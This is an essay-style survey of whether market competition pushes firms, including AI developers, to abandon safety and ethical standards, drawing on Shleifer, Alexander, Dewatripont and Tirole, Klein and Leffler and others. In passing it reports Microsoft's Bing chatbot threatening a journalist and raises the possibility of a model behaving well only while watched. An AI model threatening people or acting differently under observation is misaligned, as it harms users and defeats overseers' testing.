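# Whether competition for profit makes firms give up safety and ethical values

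## The question and the two main answers

Economists and social thinkers have long asked whether competition for profit makes firms give up safety and ethical values, and the rise of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in the question. In the simplest case, two firms sell the same product and keep the same costly standard, such as testing the product for longer than the law requires or refusing to hire children. If one firm drops the standard, it can sell at a lower price or sooner, and the other has to decide how to respond.

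One answer, the race argument, is that when one firm lowers a standard to cut costs, its rival must follow. The first firm can charge less, and most buyers take the cheaper product. A rival that keeps the standard loses sales, and with them the money to invest and to pay good staff, until it gives way or closes. Its owners may hate this, but they may also reason that refusing changes little, because the other firm will make every sale they turn down (replacement logic). The result is a competitive race in which each firm lowers the standard because rivals do or may, though most would prefer that all kept it. If the argument is right, good intentions inside a firm do little to protect the standard, and only something that binds every firm at once, usually a law, can maintain it.

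The opposing answer, the customer argument, is that competition pushes firms to keep the standards their customers value. A firm needs people to choose to buy from it, and people do not want to be poisoned or cheated. Many also care how a producer treats its workers and animals. If a firm drops a standard its customers value, they can move to a rival that kept it. More rivals make it easier to leave, so competition prevents a firm from ignoring its customers' values as a monopolist could. The standards that do disappear are mostly ones that buyers did not think worth the cost. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett have defended views of this kind. The sociologist Georg Simmel, quoted in Hirschman's *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982), granted that people describe competition as a fight of all against all, but added that "at the same time it is the fight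 for all", meaning for the customer.

### Greed, pressure and changed values

People who blame markets for bad conduct may mean that firms are greedy, that competition makes restraint too expensive even for owners who are not greedy, or that taking part in markets changes what people value. These claims are easy to confuse, but each implies a different remedy.

One way to tell whether greed or competitive pressure keeps standards low is to imagine replacing every owner in an industry with a kinder one. If greed was the cause, standards would rise and stay up, but if pressure was the cause, they would sink back within a few years. A historical case comes close to this test. Early in 1863, 26 firms with large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, asked for a law to limit children's working hours. They deplored the existing practice and said that no agreement among manufacturers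 could end it. Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, cites their petition to support his claim that the treatment of workers does not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist". *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (Shleifer 2004) makes the same distinction between competition and greed in the terms of modern economics.

Owners who ask Parliament to restrain them do not seem to be simple villains, though their motives can be mixed. In the same note, Marx describes the cotton manufacturers of Blackburn, who agreed to shorten hours in their mills until November 1871. The wealthier firms used the cut in output to expand at the expense of the small ones. The small employers, who were losing business, then also sought a higher standard. They urged their own workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign.

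The other answer is that competition changes people's values. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in 1976 that markets depend on honesty, trust and restraint inherited from earlier societies, and that they wear these values away. Hirschman calls this the self-destruction thesis. If it is true, both of the usual remedies weaken, since voters who care less will not demand laws and shoppers who care less will not pay for ethical goods. The race argument could be true even if Hirsch's claim is false, as with the Staffordshire potters, who had kept their values but had no way to act on them.

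### Four concepts and two egg farms

Suppose that two farms supply a town with eggs. Neither keeps its hens in cages, although cages would cut its costs.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a sale that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. If manure from an egg farm runs into a stream, the families downstream bear the cost whether or not they buy its eggs. A shopper in town who buys the eggs has no selfish reason to pay for a cleaner farm.

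A hidden quality is a feature of a product that the buyer cannot check even after using it, such as how the producer made or tested it. For example, people can smell that an egg is rotten, but they can't tell from eating it whether the hen lived in a cage, so they have to rely on a label, an inspector or the farm's reputation.

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would give for a product or for one feature of it. A shopper who would pay up to $4.00 for a carton of eggs from caged hens and up to $4.60 for one from uncaged hens is willing to pay 60 cents more for uncaged hens. The extra 60 cents covers the farm's cost of going without cages if that cost is 50 cents a carton, but not if it is 80 cents.

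Revealed preference is what people value, as inferred from what they buy or use rather than what they say. A shopper who tells a survey that cages are wrong but then buys cheaper eggs from caged hens seems to value the hens' welfare at less than the difference in price. This inference holds only if she could tell which eggs came from caged hens. When buyers can't detect a quality, their purchases reveal little about how much they care about it.

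### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model for the race argument is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had. The name comes from a story about two suspects who are each tempted to inform on the other.

In this example, two neighbouring farms each earn $10,000 a month while neither uses cages. If only one switches to cages, it cuts its price, takes customers from the other and earns $14,000, while the other's earnings fall to $4,000. If both switch, prices fall as far as costs did and each earns $10,000 again. Each farmer also dislikes cages enough to give up $3,000 a month to avoid using them. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the two farmers, in thousands of dollars a month, after subtracting $3,000 from the earnings of any farmer who uses cages.

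| | Farm B keeps the standard | Farm B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Farm A keeps the standard | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 4, B: 11 |
| Farm A drops it | A: 11, B: 4 | A: 7, B: 7 |

A does better by dropping the standard whether B keeps it (11 against 10) or drops it (7 against 4). The same is true for B, so both drop it and get 7 each, when they could have had 10 each by keeping it. A promise to keep the standard does not help by itself, because each still gains by breaking it.

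The outcome depends on the size of the farmers' scruple. If it is zero, the farmers face no dilemma, because they both switch and earn what they earned before, and only the hens are worse off. If it is between zero and $4,000 a month, both switch even though each would prefer that neither had, as in the table. Between $4,000 and $6,000 there are two stable outcomes, and each farmer keeps the standard only if he trusts the other to keep it. Above $6,000 both keep it regardless. This bears on an exchange familiar to people who write about AI risk. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* is pessimistic about competitive traps, and Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that he seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and that even 95 per cent selfishness would improve the picture. It would in some markets, but in this example a farmer with a scruple of $1,000 a month still buys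 the cages.

Outsiders can also change what farms earn. A fine of more than $3,000 a month for using cages makes keeping the standard the better choice whatever the neighbour does, which is roughly what the potters wanted from Parliament. Customers can have the same effect without a law. If a trusted label shows which eggs came from caged hens, and enough shoppers will pay extra for the others, a farm might earn $11,000 if it alone keeps the standard and only $9,000 if it alone drops it. Even a farmer with no scruples would then keep his hens out of cages. Much of the disagreement between the race argument and the customer argument is about which numbers describe real markets.

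### Four questions to ask of any market

If the harm falls on the buyer, the buyer has a reason to pay to prevent it. If it falls on a family downstream, the customer argument relies on the buyer's sympathy for strangers, which may be real but is usually weaker than the wish not to be hurt.

A firm earns nothing from being careful if customers cannot tell it from a careless one. Labels, inspections and warranties exist partly to help customers tell the difference, and each works only to the extent that people trust it.

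A firm may be unable to raise prices enough to cover the cost of a safety or ethical standard, even if buyers value the standard and can easily see whether the firm meets it. The buyers may be too poor to pay more, a contract may fix the price, or the firm may give the product away.

A first-mover prize is the extra gain that goes to whoever reaches a goal before its rivals. For example, a newspaper that spends one more day checking a story may see a rival publish it first. Where the prize is large, a standard that takes time can be harder to keep than one that costs money, because a late firm cannot always make up the loss by charging more.

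### An old dispute and its return

The eighteenth-century optimists thought that commerce improved people's character, as well as that customers restrain firms. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that "wherever there is commerce, manners are gentle," and Hirschman shows how widely others repeated him. Adam Smith explained why in *Part II: Of Police*, from his lectures of the 1760s. He thought the Dutch were the most commercial people in Europe and the most faithful to their word, and he attributed this to self-interest, not national character. A dealer who makes twenty contracts a day would lose more by merely appearing to cheat than he could gain by cheating. Smith thought ambassadors cheat more because their nations deal with each other only two or three times a century, so one fraud can be worth more than a good reputation.

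The mechanism works only if the victim notices and the parties meet again, so it does not protect the family downstream. Hirschman adds that it fits badly with the perfect competition of economics textbooks, in which buyers and sellers never get to know each other. Smith also saw harm in commerce, and complained that boys of six or seven in Birmingham were earning threepence or sixpence a day when they should have been learning to read.

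Hirschman thinks the Industrial Revolution put the gentle view of commerce out of fashion. Marx described competition as a set of "external coercive laws" that every capitalist has to obey. At the end of the nineteenth century, Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* that "freedom from scruple" helps a person get rich, and that money-making occupations both select for that trait and train people in it. His argument combines the claim about pressure with the claim about changed values. Hirschman himself concluded that both sides are very probably right at once. In his view, markets use up moral habits and also replenish them, and the balance differs from case to case.

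AI has revived the debate because the four questions seem to have awkward answers there. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images. Companies keep much of what they know about their models private. Even they know a model's quality only in part, because tests before release often fail to predict how it will behave in use. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. People in the field use the term "alignment tax" for the money, time or performance a company gives up to make a system behave as intended.

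Yet in 2025 twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, policies that set out which model risks trigger which safeguards, delays or halts. Most such efforts are voluntary, and we would not expect them if companies were simply racing each other. Companies may be responding to customers, conscience or the prospect of regulation. The frameworks may also be little burden as long as nothing triggers them. Frontier developers, which train some of the most capable models, matter most here, and Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well these companies' safety measures work over time.

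### What the evidence can settle

Formal models, like the table of egg farms, show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether those assumptions are true. A small change in the numbers can also reverse the result.

Controlled experiments come closest to isolating cause, since chance alone decides who competes. But they mostly test individuals rather than firms, with small stakes over a short time, and their results depend heavily on the design. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) measured how much in *Competition and moral behavior*. They had 45 research teams each design a test of whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly divided 18,123 participants among the designs. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by a little under a tenth of a standard deviation, but the true effect varied between designs by about twice that amount. If the effects follow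 a bell curve, something like three in ten reasonable designs would show competition improving behaviour, so a single experiment, however famous, is weak evidence in either direction.

Data from ordinary industries cover real firms with real money at stake, but the effect of competition is hard to isolate because competition rarely increases without other changes, such as new technology or new rules. Firms that cut corners also try to keep this out of the records. Purchase data show what buyers paid for, given the prices and the information they had, but leave out people who are harmed without buying anything. Surveys can include those people, but they measure what people say rather than how they act.

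The record of AI companies is the most direct evidence of how competition affects AI developers. It is also the hardest to interpret, because there are few frontier developers and nobody can observe how the same company would behave without rivals. When a company loosens a safety commitment and blames competition, competition may be the real reason or an excuse for something the company wanted to do anyway.

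## The argument that competition forces firms to drop their standards

According to the race argument, a firm must follow a rival that drops a standard or lose its customers. Shleifer adds a reason why owners may drop a standard even before their firms' survival is at stake. He assumes that owners will give up some profit to behave well, and that good behaviour is what economists call a normal good, one that people buy more of as their incomes rise. When rivals cut their costs with a condemned practice, prices fall, and so do the other owners' incomes. Those owners are then willing to give up less profit to behave well, and eventually they adopt the practice too.

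Suppose a firm sells a product for 130 a unit. Each unit costs 100 to make, or 90 if the firm uses the practice. If the owner avoids the practice, she earns 30 a unit instead of 40, giving up a quarter of her possible profit. Then new firms that use the practice enter the market and push the price down to 92. They earn 2 a unit, while the first firm loses 8, so its owner must adopt the practice or leave the market.

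Shleifer's argument also applies at prices above 92. If entry lowered the price only to 105, the clean firm would still earn 5 a unit and could survive. But its owner would be giving up two-thirds of the 15 she could earn, and on Shleifer's assumption many owners would stop paying to stay clean. She has a choice at 105 that she doesn't have at 92, and the outcome depends on how a lower income affects her scruples, which is a question about psychology more than about markets.

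### Child labour and four other practices

Shleifer's first example is child labour. Children are cheaper to hire than adults, even after allowing for their lower output, so a firm that hires them can undercut one that refuses. Families also compete with their neighbours for food or status. Parents who send their children to work gain an advantage, which pushes their neighbours to do the same.

He does not conclude that child labour is always inefficient. For many poor families the alternative is malnutrition, and he expects fewer children to work where parents can borrow and schools are available. If he is right, better schools and credit could reduce child labour even if factory owners' values did not change.

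His second example is corruption. An importer who bribes a customs officer to overlook a tariff lowers his costs, so his competitors have to bribe too, and neither party to the bribe has a reason to report it. A bribe for a permit that the firm was already entitled to raises its costs, so competition between firms does not spread it in the same way. (Competition for government jobs can, if senior officials sell posts to whoever expects to collect the most.)

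The next two examples come from the technology bubble around 2000. Shleifer suggests that firms paid executives enormous sums partly because some executives were good at talking up the share price, which made it cheaper to raise money. Firms also exaggerated their earnings, because a high share price let them buy rivals with their own stock and made them less likely to be bought themselves. Finally, universities that make money from sport or commercial research can spend it on attracting professors and students, so other universities follow. This practice raises revenue instead of cutting costs, but competition spreads it in the same way.

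Shleifer's model resembles Gary Becker's 1957 analysis of discrimination, in which the same competitive pressure does some good. An employer who refuses to hire from a minority pays more for labour than one who hires anybody, and competition tends to drive him out, just as it makes ethical standards hard to maintain when they raise a firm's costs.

### Shleifer's remedies and his optimism about growth

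Shleifer doubts that customers will solve the problem in time. In the short run, he writes, "people want cheaper shoes", and most do not care who makes them. A subcontractor that refuses to hire children and waits for public opinion to change will probably go out of business before it does.

Persuasion works better on firms that earn more than they need to survive. Protesters can influence Nike, which profits from its name, and they can slow down universities with large endowments, but they can do little with a firm that barely breaks even. Shleifer is also fairly pessimistic about regulation, especially where the state is weak, because the government is trying to stop firms from doing something that saves them money. This is a problem for the race argument, whose usual remedy is a law that binds every firm. If inspectors do not enforce the law, the honest firm still has a cost of 100 while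 its rival has a cost of 90.

He nevertheless thinks competition probably improves ethical behaviour in the long run. Competition drives innovation and growth, and people in richer societies pay more for ethical conduct, both when they shop and by funding governments that can enforce their laws. He adds, citing the economist Benjamin Friedman, that people become less tribal in their moral views as they grow richer.

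This is consistent with the rest of his argument because competition can lower shoe manufacturers' profits while making their country richer. The improvement then has to come from buyers and voters, since the manufacturers have no more money to spend on ethical conduct than before. Shleifer doesn't estimate how long this takes. It is a reasonable hope for child labour, which a later generation can abolish, but not for irreversible harm.

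### Alexander's general version

The blogger Scott Alexander made the argument much more general in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). People compete on some measure, such as profit, and one of them finds a way to do better on it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the rest copy them or disappear. In the end everyone is about as competitive as before, but what they sacrificed is gone. Alexander calls this process Moloch, after the god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and gives fourteen examples. One is a sweatshop owner who would like to pay his workers more but would go bankrupt if he did.

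Although the examples share a name, they don't all work the same way. Some depend on externalities. In a story that Nintil retells, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's pollution costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm has one, each earns $700, but a farmer who disconnects his filter earns $999 while the others earn $699. He saves $300 and bears only $1 of the $1,000 of damage he does. If he bore all of it, he would keep the filter. Arms races are similar, because each country's weapons make its neighbours less safe.

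Other examples depend on hidden flaws. Alexander imagines an Ethiopian coffee plantation that sells to Americans, and he grants that it will lose customers if its coffee gets too bad. But if the growers find a pesticide that increases their yield and makes coffee drinkers ill, every plantation will be under pressure to use it until the drinkers or regulators find out. His example of scientists who keep using unreliable statistics also depends partly on hidden flaws, since readers often cannot tell a solid result from a lucky one.

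The sweatshop example is ordinary cost-cutting and does not depend on an externality or a secret. The people who lose are the workers, who agreed to the job because their alternatives were worse. A plantation that replaces its pickers with machines also cuts costs at its workers' expense. Economists usually welcome cost-cutting because it makes goods cheaper, so Alexander needs a separate argument that the loss to workers outweighs the gain to everyone else. Nintil replies that sweatshops tend to pay more than the local alternatives. He also points out that the owners may not care about their workers, in which case they do not face a coordination problem.

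A few of the examples, such as farmers displacing hunter-gatherers and cancer cells displacing healthy ones, are not about markets. Firms, unlike cells, can foresee what is coming. The fish farmers can at least sign a contract or ask for a law, even if they sometimes fail.

The most common objection to Alexander is that he assumes perfect competition, in which no firm has any profit to spare. In *Perfect Competition*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this would destroy everything firms do not compete on, but he argues that competition must be imperfect because plenty of value remains. This is a good reply to the claim that markets must destroy everything we care about. It is less useful for judging a particular industry, where we would need to know how much profit firms have to spare and whether new entrants are reducing it. Alexander also credits spare resources, physical limits, the need to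 please customers and voters, and coordination through laws and customs with keeping things from being worse already, and he worries that technology will weaken the first three.

### Why more rivals need not worsen conduct

Shleifer and Alexander both assume that stronger competition puts more pressure on a firm to lower its standards. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) show that this is not necessarily true, even if owners accept the replacement logic and customers prefer firms with low standards.

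They had given the replacement logic a simple formula in an earlier draft, *Incentives and Ethics* (2019). An owner who serves D customers values her business at

[f − γ + α(w − w\*)] × D

Here f is the price, and γ is the cost of serving a customer. The effect on society of serving a customer in the way the seller chooses is w, and the effect if a rival serves that customer instead is w\*. The weight the seller puts on society's welfare relative to profit is α. If she behaves exactly as her rivals do, w equals w\* and the moral term disappears. An arms dealer who reasons like this feels no guilt about selling to a dictator who would have bought the same weapons elsewhere.

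But the formula implies only that taking a customer from an equally bad rival does no harm. Lowering w still makes things worse for everyone she serves. A doctor who accepts the replacement logic still has a reason not to overprescribe opioids to the patients who would have stayed with her anyway.

Now suppose that more competitors arrive. Customers can leave more easily, so a firm that keeps a standard they dislike loses more of them. That is the familiar half of the argument. But competition also lowers prices, so each lost customer was worth less to the firm. With freely set prices, and under two further assumptions, Dewatripont and Tirole find that the two effects cancel exactly. The owner chooses the standard *a* at which

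αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The left side is the moral value to her, per unit sold, of raising the standard slightly. On the right, c′ is the increase in her unit cost and φ′ is the price cut that would keep her customers from leaving. If customers like the higher standard, φ′ is negative. The number of rivals does not appear on either side, because the owner can always raise her standard, adjust her price to keep the same customers, and judge whether the change was worth it on each unit. The answer does not depend on how many units she sells.

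In the earlier example, suppose one owner would give up 12 a unit to avoid the practice and another would give up only 6. At a price of 130, the first avoids it, because her profit of 30 plus 12 is more than the 40 she would earn with it. The second uses it, because 30 plus 6 is less than 40. At a price of 105, the comparisons are 17 against 15 and 11 against 15, so neither changes her conduct. Competition has reduced each owner's profit by 25 a unit without making either behave worse.

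The effect of competition also depends on who enters the industry. If every owner would give up 12 a unit to avoid the practice, competition can push the price down to about 100 but not much further, because an owner who used the practice would spend 90 a unit and feel guilt equivalent to losing another 12. The price reaches 92 only if someone enters who would give up less than 2 a unit to avoid the practice. In this example, the clean firm is in trouble only because it has an unscrupulous competitor, however many scrupulous ones it has.

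### What the result assumes

Shleifer would object that the first owner's scruple will not stay at 12 as she gets poorer. Dewatripont and Tirole's 2023 model leaves this out, because a dollar is worth the same to the owners however much they earn. They considered it in the 2019 draft, for suppliers who attract customers by behaving badly and who do not set their own fee. A lower fee makes the supplier poorer, which weakens her scruples, but it also makes each customer less worth attracting, so the net effect is unclear. That answer does not cover a practice that cuts costs, like the one in the example. The practice saves 10 a unit at any price, so nothing offsets the effect of lower income on the owner's scruple. Shleifer is right about this case if ethical behaviour is a normal good.

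The result also requires the cost of a standard to rise in proportion to sales. The cost of paying adult wages roughly does, but the cost of many safety measures does not. A $1 million test adds $1 a unit for a firm that sells a million units and $10 a unit for a firm that sells a hundred thousand. If new entrants divide the market into smaller pieces, the test becomes harder to afford. Testing an AI model before release seems similar, since much of the cost does not depend on how many people will use the model. Dewatripont and Tirole also leave out any first-mover prize, which is central to most formal models of AI developers.

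The remaining assumption is that owners care about consequences, so that selling twice as many harmful products feels twice as bad. But some people object to the act itself, however often they do it. For them, competition matters because it changes the size of the firm. An owner who refuses on principle gives up more money if her business is large than if it is small. She therefore gives up less when new firms enter and every firm shrinks, and more when competition makes each surviving firm larger.

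### When firms cannot change their prices

If firms cannot cut their prices, competition can make it more costly to keep their standards, because they lose more customers but still earn the same profit on each one. Suppose that a doctor has 100 patients and earns $20 a visit after costs, at a fee set by the government. Some of her patients want false sick notes. If there are few other doctors nearby, refusing loses her 5 patients and costs her $100. If there are many, it loses her 40 patients and costs her $800. If she would give up to $300 to stay honest, she refuses in the first case and writes the notes in the second. With free prices, competition might have cut her earnings to $2.50 a visit, and losing 40 patients would again have cost her only $100.

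For identical firms in a market where everyone buys from someone, Dewatripont and Tirole write the condition as

[αW′(a) − c′(a)] / φ′(a) = η × (p − c)/p

where η measures how readily customers leave when the price rises, and (p − c)/p is the share of the price that the firm keeps as profit. When firms set their own prices, the right side always equals 1, because firms facing more mobile customers have to accept a smaller margin. When someone else sets the price, the margin stays put while η rises, and the standard falls. A higher fixed price makes this worse, because each customer is then more worth winning by bad means.

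This argument assumes that customers want firms to lower their standards. They may want this because someone else bears the harm, as with a false sick note, because they are giving in to temptation, as with opioids, or because they believed a misleading advertisement. If customers prefer higher standards, competition at a fixed price improves conduct instead, because firms can attract customers only by behaving better.

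Fixed prices are common enough for this to be a serious exception. Governments set fees for taxis, notaries and many doctors, and sometimes for vehicle emissions tests, while franchisors and app stores restrict what their sellers may charge. The 2019 draft adds free apps. An app company may earn enough from advertising and data to be willing to pay its users, but bots would collect the payments, so the price stays at zero. Companies then compete in other ways, and Dewatripont and Tirole think these companies do more to reassure users about privacy than to protect it.

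### Scrupulous firms and non-profits

A firm may also be unable to keep its standards because it has no profit left to give up. If the price falls to 92, the owner who would give up 12 a unit to avoid the practice still prefers to stay clean. She loses 8 a unit but values a clear conscience at 12, which leaves her 4 ahead, while the practice would earn her only 2. But she has to pay her suppliers in money, so unless someone covers her losses, she must adopt the practice or close. The irrelevance result holds for firms that can follow their preferences and still break even, which the most ethical firms are the least likely to be able to do.

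Non-profits are in a similar position, because they use any surplus to pay for higher standards and have no profit margin to give up. Dewatripont and Tirole show that when customers favour low standards and competition is intense, every supplier ends up close to the standard of the least ethical one. A single for-profit entrant can have this effect on a market that had only non-profits. They cite a 2005 study by Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock, who found that non-profit hospitals facing more for-profit competition tied their managers' pay and job security more closely to financial results. This fits the theory, though it concerns managers' incentives rather than the treatment of patients.

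The scruples of workers and investors withstand competition better than an owner's willingness to lose money. If people will work for a clean firm for less money, its costs fall. Suppose they accept wages that are lower by 12 a unit. The clean firm's cost falls from 100 to 88, so it can undercut a rival whose cost is 90, and competition does not remove this advantage.

Dewatripont and Tirole therefore advise governments against weakening competition in general in response to bad conduct. They prefer shielding non-profits from for-profit rivals, making firms' conduct more visible, or changing how companies are governed. One such change in governance is the benefit corporation, a legal form that protects managers who put a stated social purpose ahead of maximum profit.

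### Which markets invite misconduct

Financial scandals have occurred in markets with many firms and in markets with few, so competition is not simply their cause or their cure. British firms mis-sold payment protection insurance, which covers a borrower's repayments, in a market with 6,619 active firms in 2008. The banks involved in the LIBOR scandal helped set an important interest rate in panels of 7 to 18 members. In *Competition and Misconduct*, Thanassoulis (2023) tries to explain why misconduct can occur in both kinds of market.

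In his model, firms set prices, customers choose a firm, and each firm then secretly decides how much to cheat them. Cheating raises profit, but it troubles the owner's conscience and may lead to a penalty that takes a share of the firm's profits. If a new competitor takes some of a firm's customers and prices stay the same, the firm cheats exactly as much as before, because it has fewer people to cheat but also fewer to feel guilty about and less profit to lose. This reasoning is close to Dewatripont and Tirole's, but the two differ when prices change, because a firm with a thin profit margin has less to lose to a penalty.

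In what Thanassoulis calls a mass market, customers see the products as similar, and firms respond to entry by cutting prices. Margins shrink, and cheating increases once the number of firms passes a certain point. His example is independent financial advice. In a niche market, each firm has some customers who strongly prefer it. When a competitor takes its other customers, the firm raises its price for those who remain. Its margin grows, so it has more to lose by cheating and cheats less. Credit cards may be a niche market, since interest rates have stayed high despite hundreds of competing banks.

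When firms cheat, they gain an extra 50 cents per unit from cheating for every $1 that competition takes off their margin. If each dollar gained by cheating costs the customer more than $2, the extra harm exceeds the price cut. Customers also gain from having more firms to choose from, and whether they end up better off depends on how their tastes vary. Wary customers help reduce cheating because they suspect that a firm with a very low price will make up the difference by cheating. If the harm is large and enough customers are wary, no firm cheats.

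These results apply to misconduct that people weigh up calmly. Thanassoulis thinks that some acts provoke an immediate revulsion that hardly depends on how many people they hurt, and he models this as a fixed cost to the owner. A market with many small firms then stays honest, because no firm could earn enough from misconduct to make it worthwhile. With a moderate number of firms, the same market can settle into either honesty or widespread misconduct. He guesses that money laundering provokes this kind of revulsion and mis-selling does not, but he calls the classification an open question.

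He also doubts Shleifer's premise that richer people are more ethical. Even without that premise, his own model predicts more cheating in competitive mass markets, because the penalty for being caught shrinks along with profits. This suggests that a regulator could reduce cheating without making owners richer, by setting fines that do not fall when margins do. The improvement he predicts in niche markets is less certain, because entry weakens the deterrent if regulators find it harder to catch small firms.

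## The argument that customers' values limit what is sold

In the example of the clean firm, buyers have so far chosen the cheapest unit. At a price of 92, rivals could cover their cost of 90, but the clean firm could not cover its cost of 100. Now suppose some buyers will pay 12 more for a unit if they know its maker avoided the practice. The clean firm can charge them 104 and earn 4 a unit, twice what its rivals earn. Even rivals who cared only about money would then give up the practice. Firms would keep switching until this brought the price of clean units down to 102, where both kinds of firm earn 2 a unit.

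The argument depends on whether buyers care enough to pay a premium for products that meet their ethical standards, and whether they can tell which products do. Studies of real purchases help estimate the size of that premium, but the argument also includes claims about AI that nobody can yet test with purchase data.

### Who chooses an AI's values

Matthew Barnett expects customers and regulators to shape the values of AI systems more than developers do. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work people do, will develop gradually out of commercial products like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. At each step, he argues, a company that ignores what customers want will lose them to one that doesn't, and governments will constrain all the companies by law. Many people who worry about AI assume instead that the team that builds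 the first AGI will decide what it values. Barnett doubts that there will be a clear "first AGI", or that its makers would have that much control. If he is right, a chief executive's character matters less than the laws and market in which the company operates.

Barnett assumes that researchers will find a technical way to make an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. He also grants that training is so expensive that a few firms may dominate, that a government might take over development, and that developers may become rich enough to wield political power. These are substantial concessions, because customers can't discipline a company by leaving it unless they can switch to another.

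In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Robin Hanson expects many organisations to supply AI systems of similar ability, with law and competition pushing them all to offer civil, lawful products. Makers and customers, he writes, have then "roughly chosen" the values implicit in what an AI does. They see those values in its everyday behaviour and can test it in unusual situations. He argues that they also have good reason to keep testing, because they suffer most of the harm when it misbehaves.

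Critics object to the word "chosen" because developers train a model and then observe how it behaves, which gives them less control than writing down its values would. One reply is that GPT-4 behaved much more as people wanted after safety training than the raw model had. That is evidence of some control over ordinary behaviour, but not of how a more capable system would act in situations where nobody had tested it. Hanson answers that people, too, may behave strangely in new situations and deceive when they can get away with it, and that we manage them with testing, monitoring and the threat of punishment. These methods work if the people doing the monitoring can understand what they see.

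He also says that firms rarely cheat people in ways customers can't detect, or harm everyone a little through pollution. He gives no figures, and the mis-selling of payment protection insurance suggests that hidden cheating can become normal business.

### The claim that unsafe models will not sell

Haydn Belfield's *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023) uses the record of early chatbots to argue that safety makes commercial sense, since a company earns nothing from a model it has had to switch off. Belfield, who worked at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. By OpenAI's own tests, the model was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content. ChatGPT had already passed 100 million users without OpenAI having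 to take it down. Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days because it invented academic papers, and in 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it made racist statements.

These cases show that a company can lose a product over faults that anyone can spot within a day. But these are only a few examples, and Belfield grants that ChatGPT also benefited from a good interface and word of mouth. He also cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a journalist and then threatened him. Microsoft shortened the conversations and kept the product. Belfield also criticises Meta for releasing the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers needed to run it. The weights soon reached the forum 4chan. He expected people there to mass-produce disinformation with the model, and most of the victims would not be Meta's customers.

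OpenAI did not seem convinced that the market would ensure safety. It withheld technical details of GPT-4 partly because it feared "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards". Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in the week of the release that other developers would not adopt some of the limits OpenAI had put on its models. Some of those developers might not have needed to make a profit, so the warning doesn't refute Belfield, but it does suggest that Altman expected products with fewer limits to attract users.

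Leopold Aschenbrenner, another writer on AI, made a related argument in 2023 that relies less on customers. He argued that if a company tried to deploy a system that experts gave a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, governments, journalists, employees and the company's own board would all object. A company that wanted to sell its most powerful model would therefore have to solve alignment first. He compared this to covid, which hardly anyone seemed to be paying attention to in February 2020, a few weeks before America went into lockdown. He expected the response to AI to be just as clumsy, but strong enough to stop a company that had no convincing evidence of safety.

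This is a prediction about politics, and it holds only if people see the danger before the company acts. It also concerns deployment, but a company might train a dangerous model and use it internally without selling it. *Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit* similarly attributes corporate safety work to lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep staff. Most of these pressures come from people other than customers.

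### Reputation and the problem of false labels

The usual objection to this argument is that customers reward what appears safe. A company has a strong reason to stop its chatbot from insulting journalists, but less reason to study whether a model behaves well only while people are watching it. The second problem may be more dangerous, and customers will not notice it in ordinary use.

Suppose that, in the example, half of the units labelled "clean" are not clean. A buyer who would pay 12 extra for a certainly clean unit will pay about 6 extra for an even chance of one, so the price falls to 98. The honest firm loses 2 a unit and fails, while a firm with a false label earns 8. For the honest firm to break even, at least two-thirds of the labels must be true. Whatever share of the labels is true, a firm that lies earns 10 a unit more than an honest one, so the labels will become worthless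 unless firms are punished for lying.

The loss of future sales can punish a firm that cheats its customers. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this loss is enough to deter cheating. In their model, no court enforces a firm's promises, and managers place no value on honesty. Buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but they discover it afterwards and tell each other at no cost. A firm that cheats once can never again charge the higher price that buyers pay for good quality.

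Even so, if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of an honest unit, every firm cheats. It was earning nothing extra by being honest, so it has nothing to lose. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for high quality, and nobody makes it. High quality survives only if the price is far enough above cost. If *r* is the interest rate over the time between purchases, a firm stays honest when

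(profit from one round of cheating) / (profit from one honest round) < (1 + r)/r

At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the right side is 21, so for cheating to pay off, one round of it would have to earn 21 times as much as an honest round.

The example needs adjusting because a firm caught cheating can still sell ordinary units at 92 and earn 2 on each. At a price of 104, cheating saves the firm 10 a unit once but cuts its profit from 4 to 2 a unit in every later round. If buyers return each year and interest is 5 per cent, the lost profit is worth 40 today, so the firm stays honest. If the product lasts ten years, buyers return only once a decade and the lost profit is worth about 3, so the firm cheats.

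Competition among clean firms could ruin this arrangement by pushing the price down to 102, where none of them would have a reputation worth protecting. Klein and Leffler think buyers prevent this, because they know that below some price (102.50 here, with yearly purchases) a firm does better by cheating, and they treat anything cheaper as a warning. Firms then compete by spending on things that lose their value if the customers leave, such as an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This uses up the extra profit, and a firm that cheats loses what it spent. Advertising can work the same way for buyers who don't know a firm's costs, since heavy spending on a brand suggests the firm has a lot to lose.

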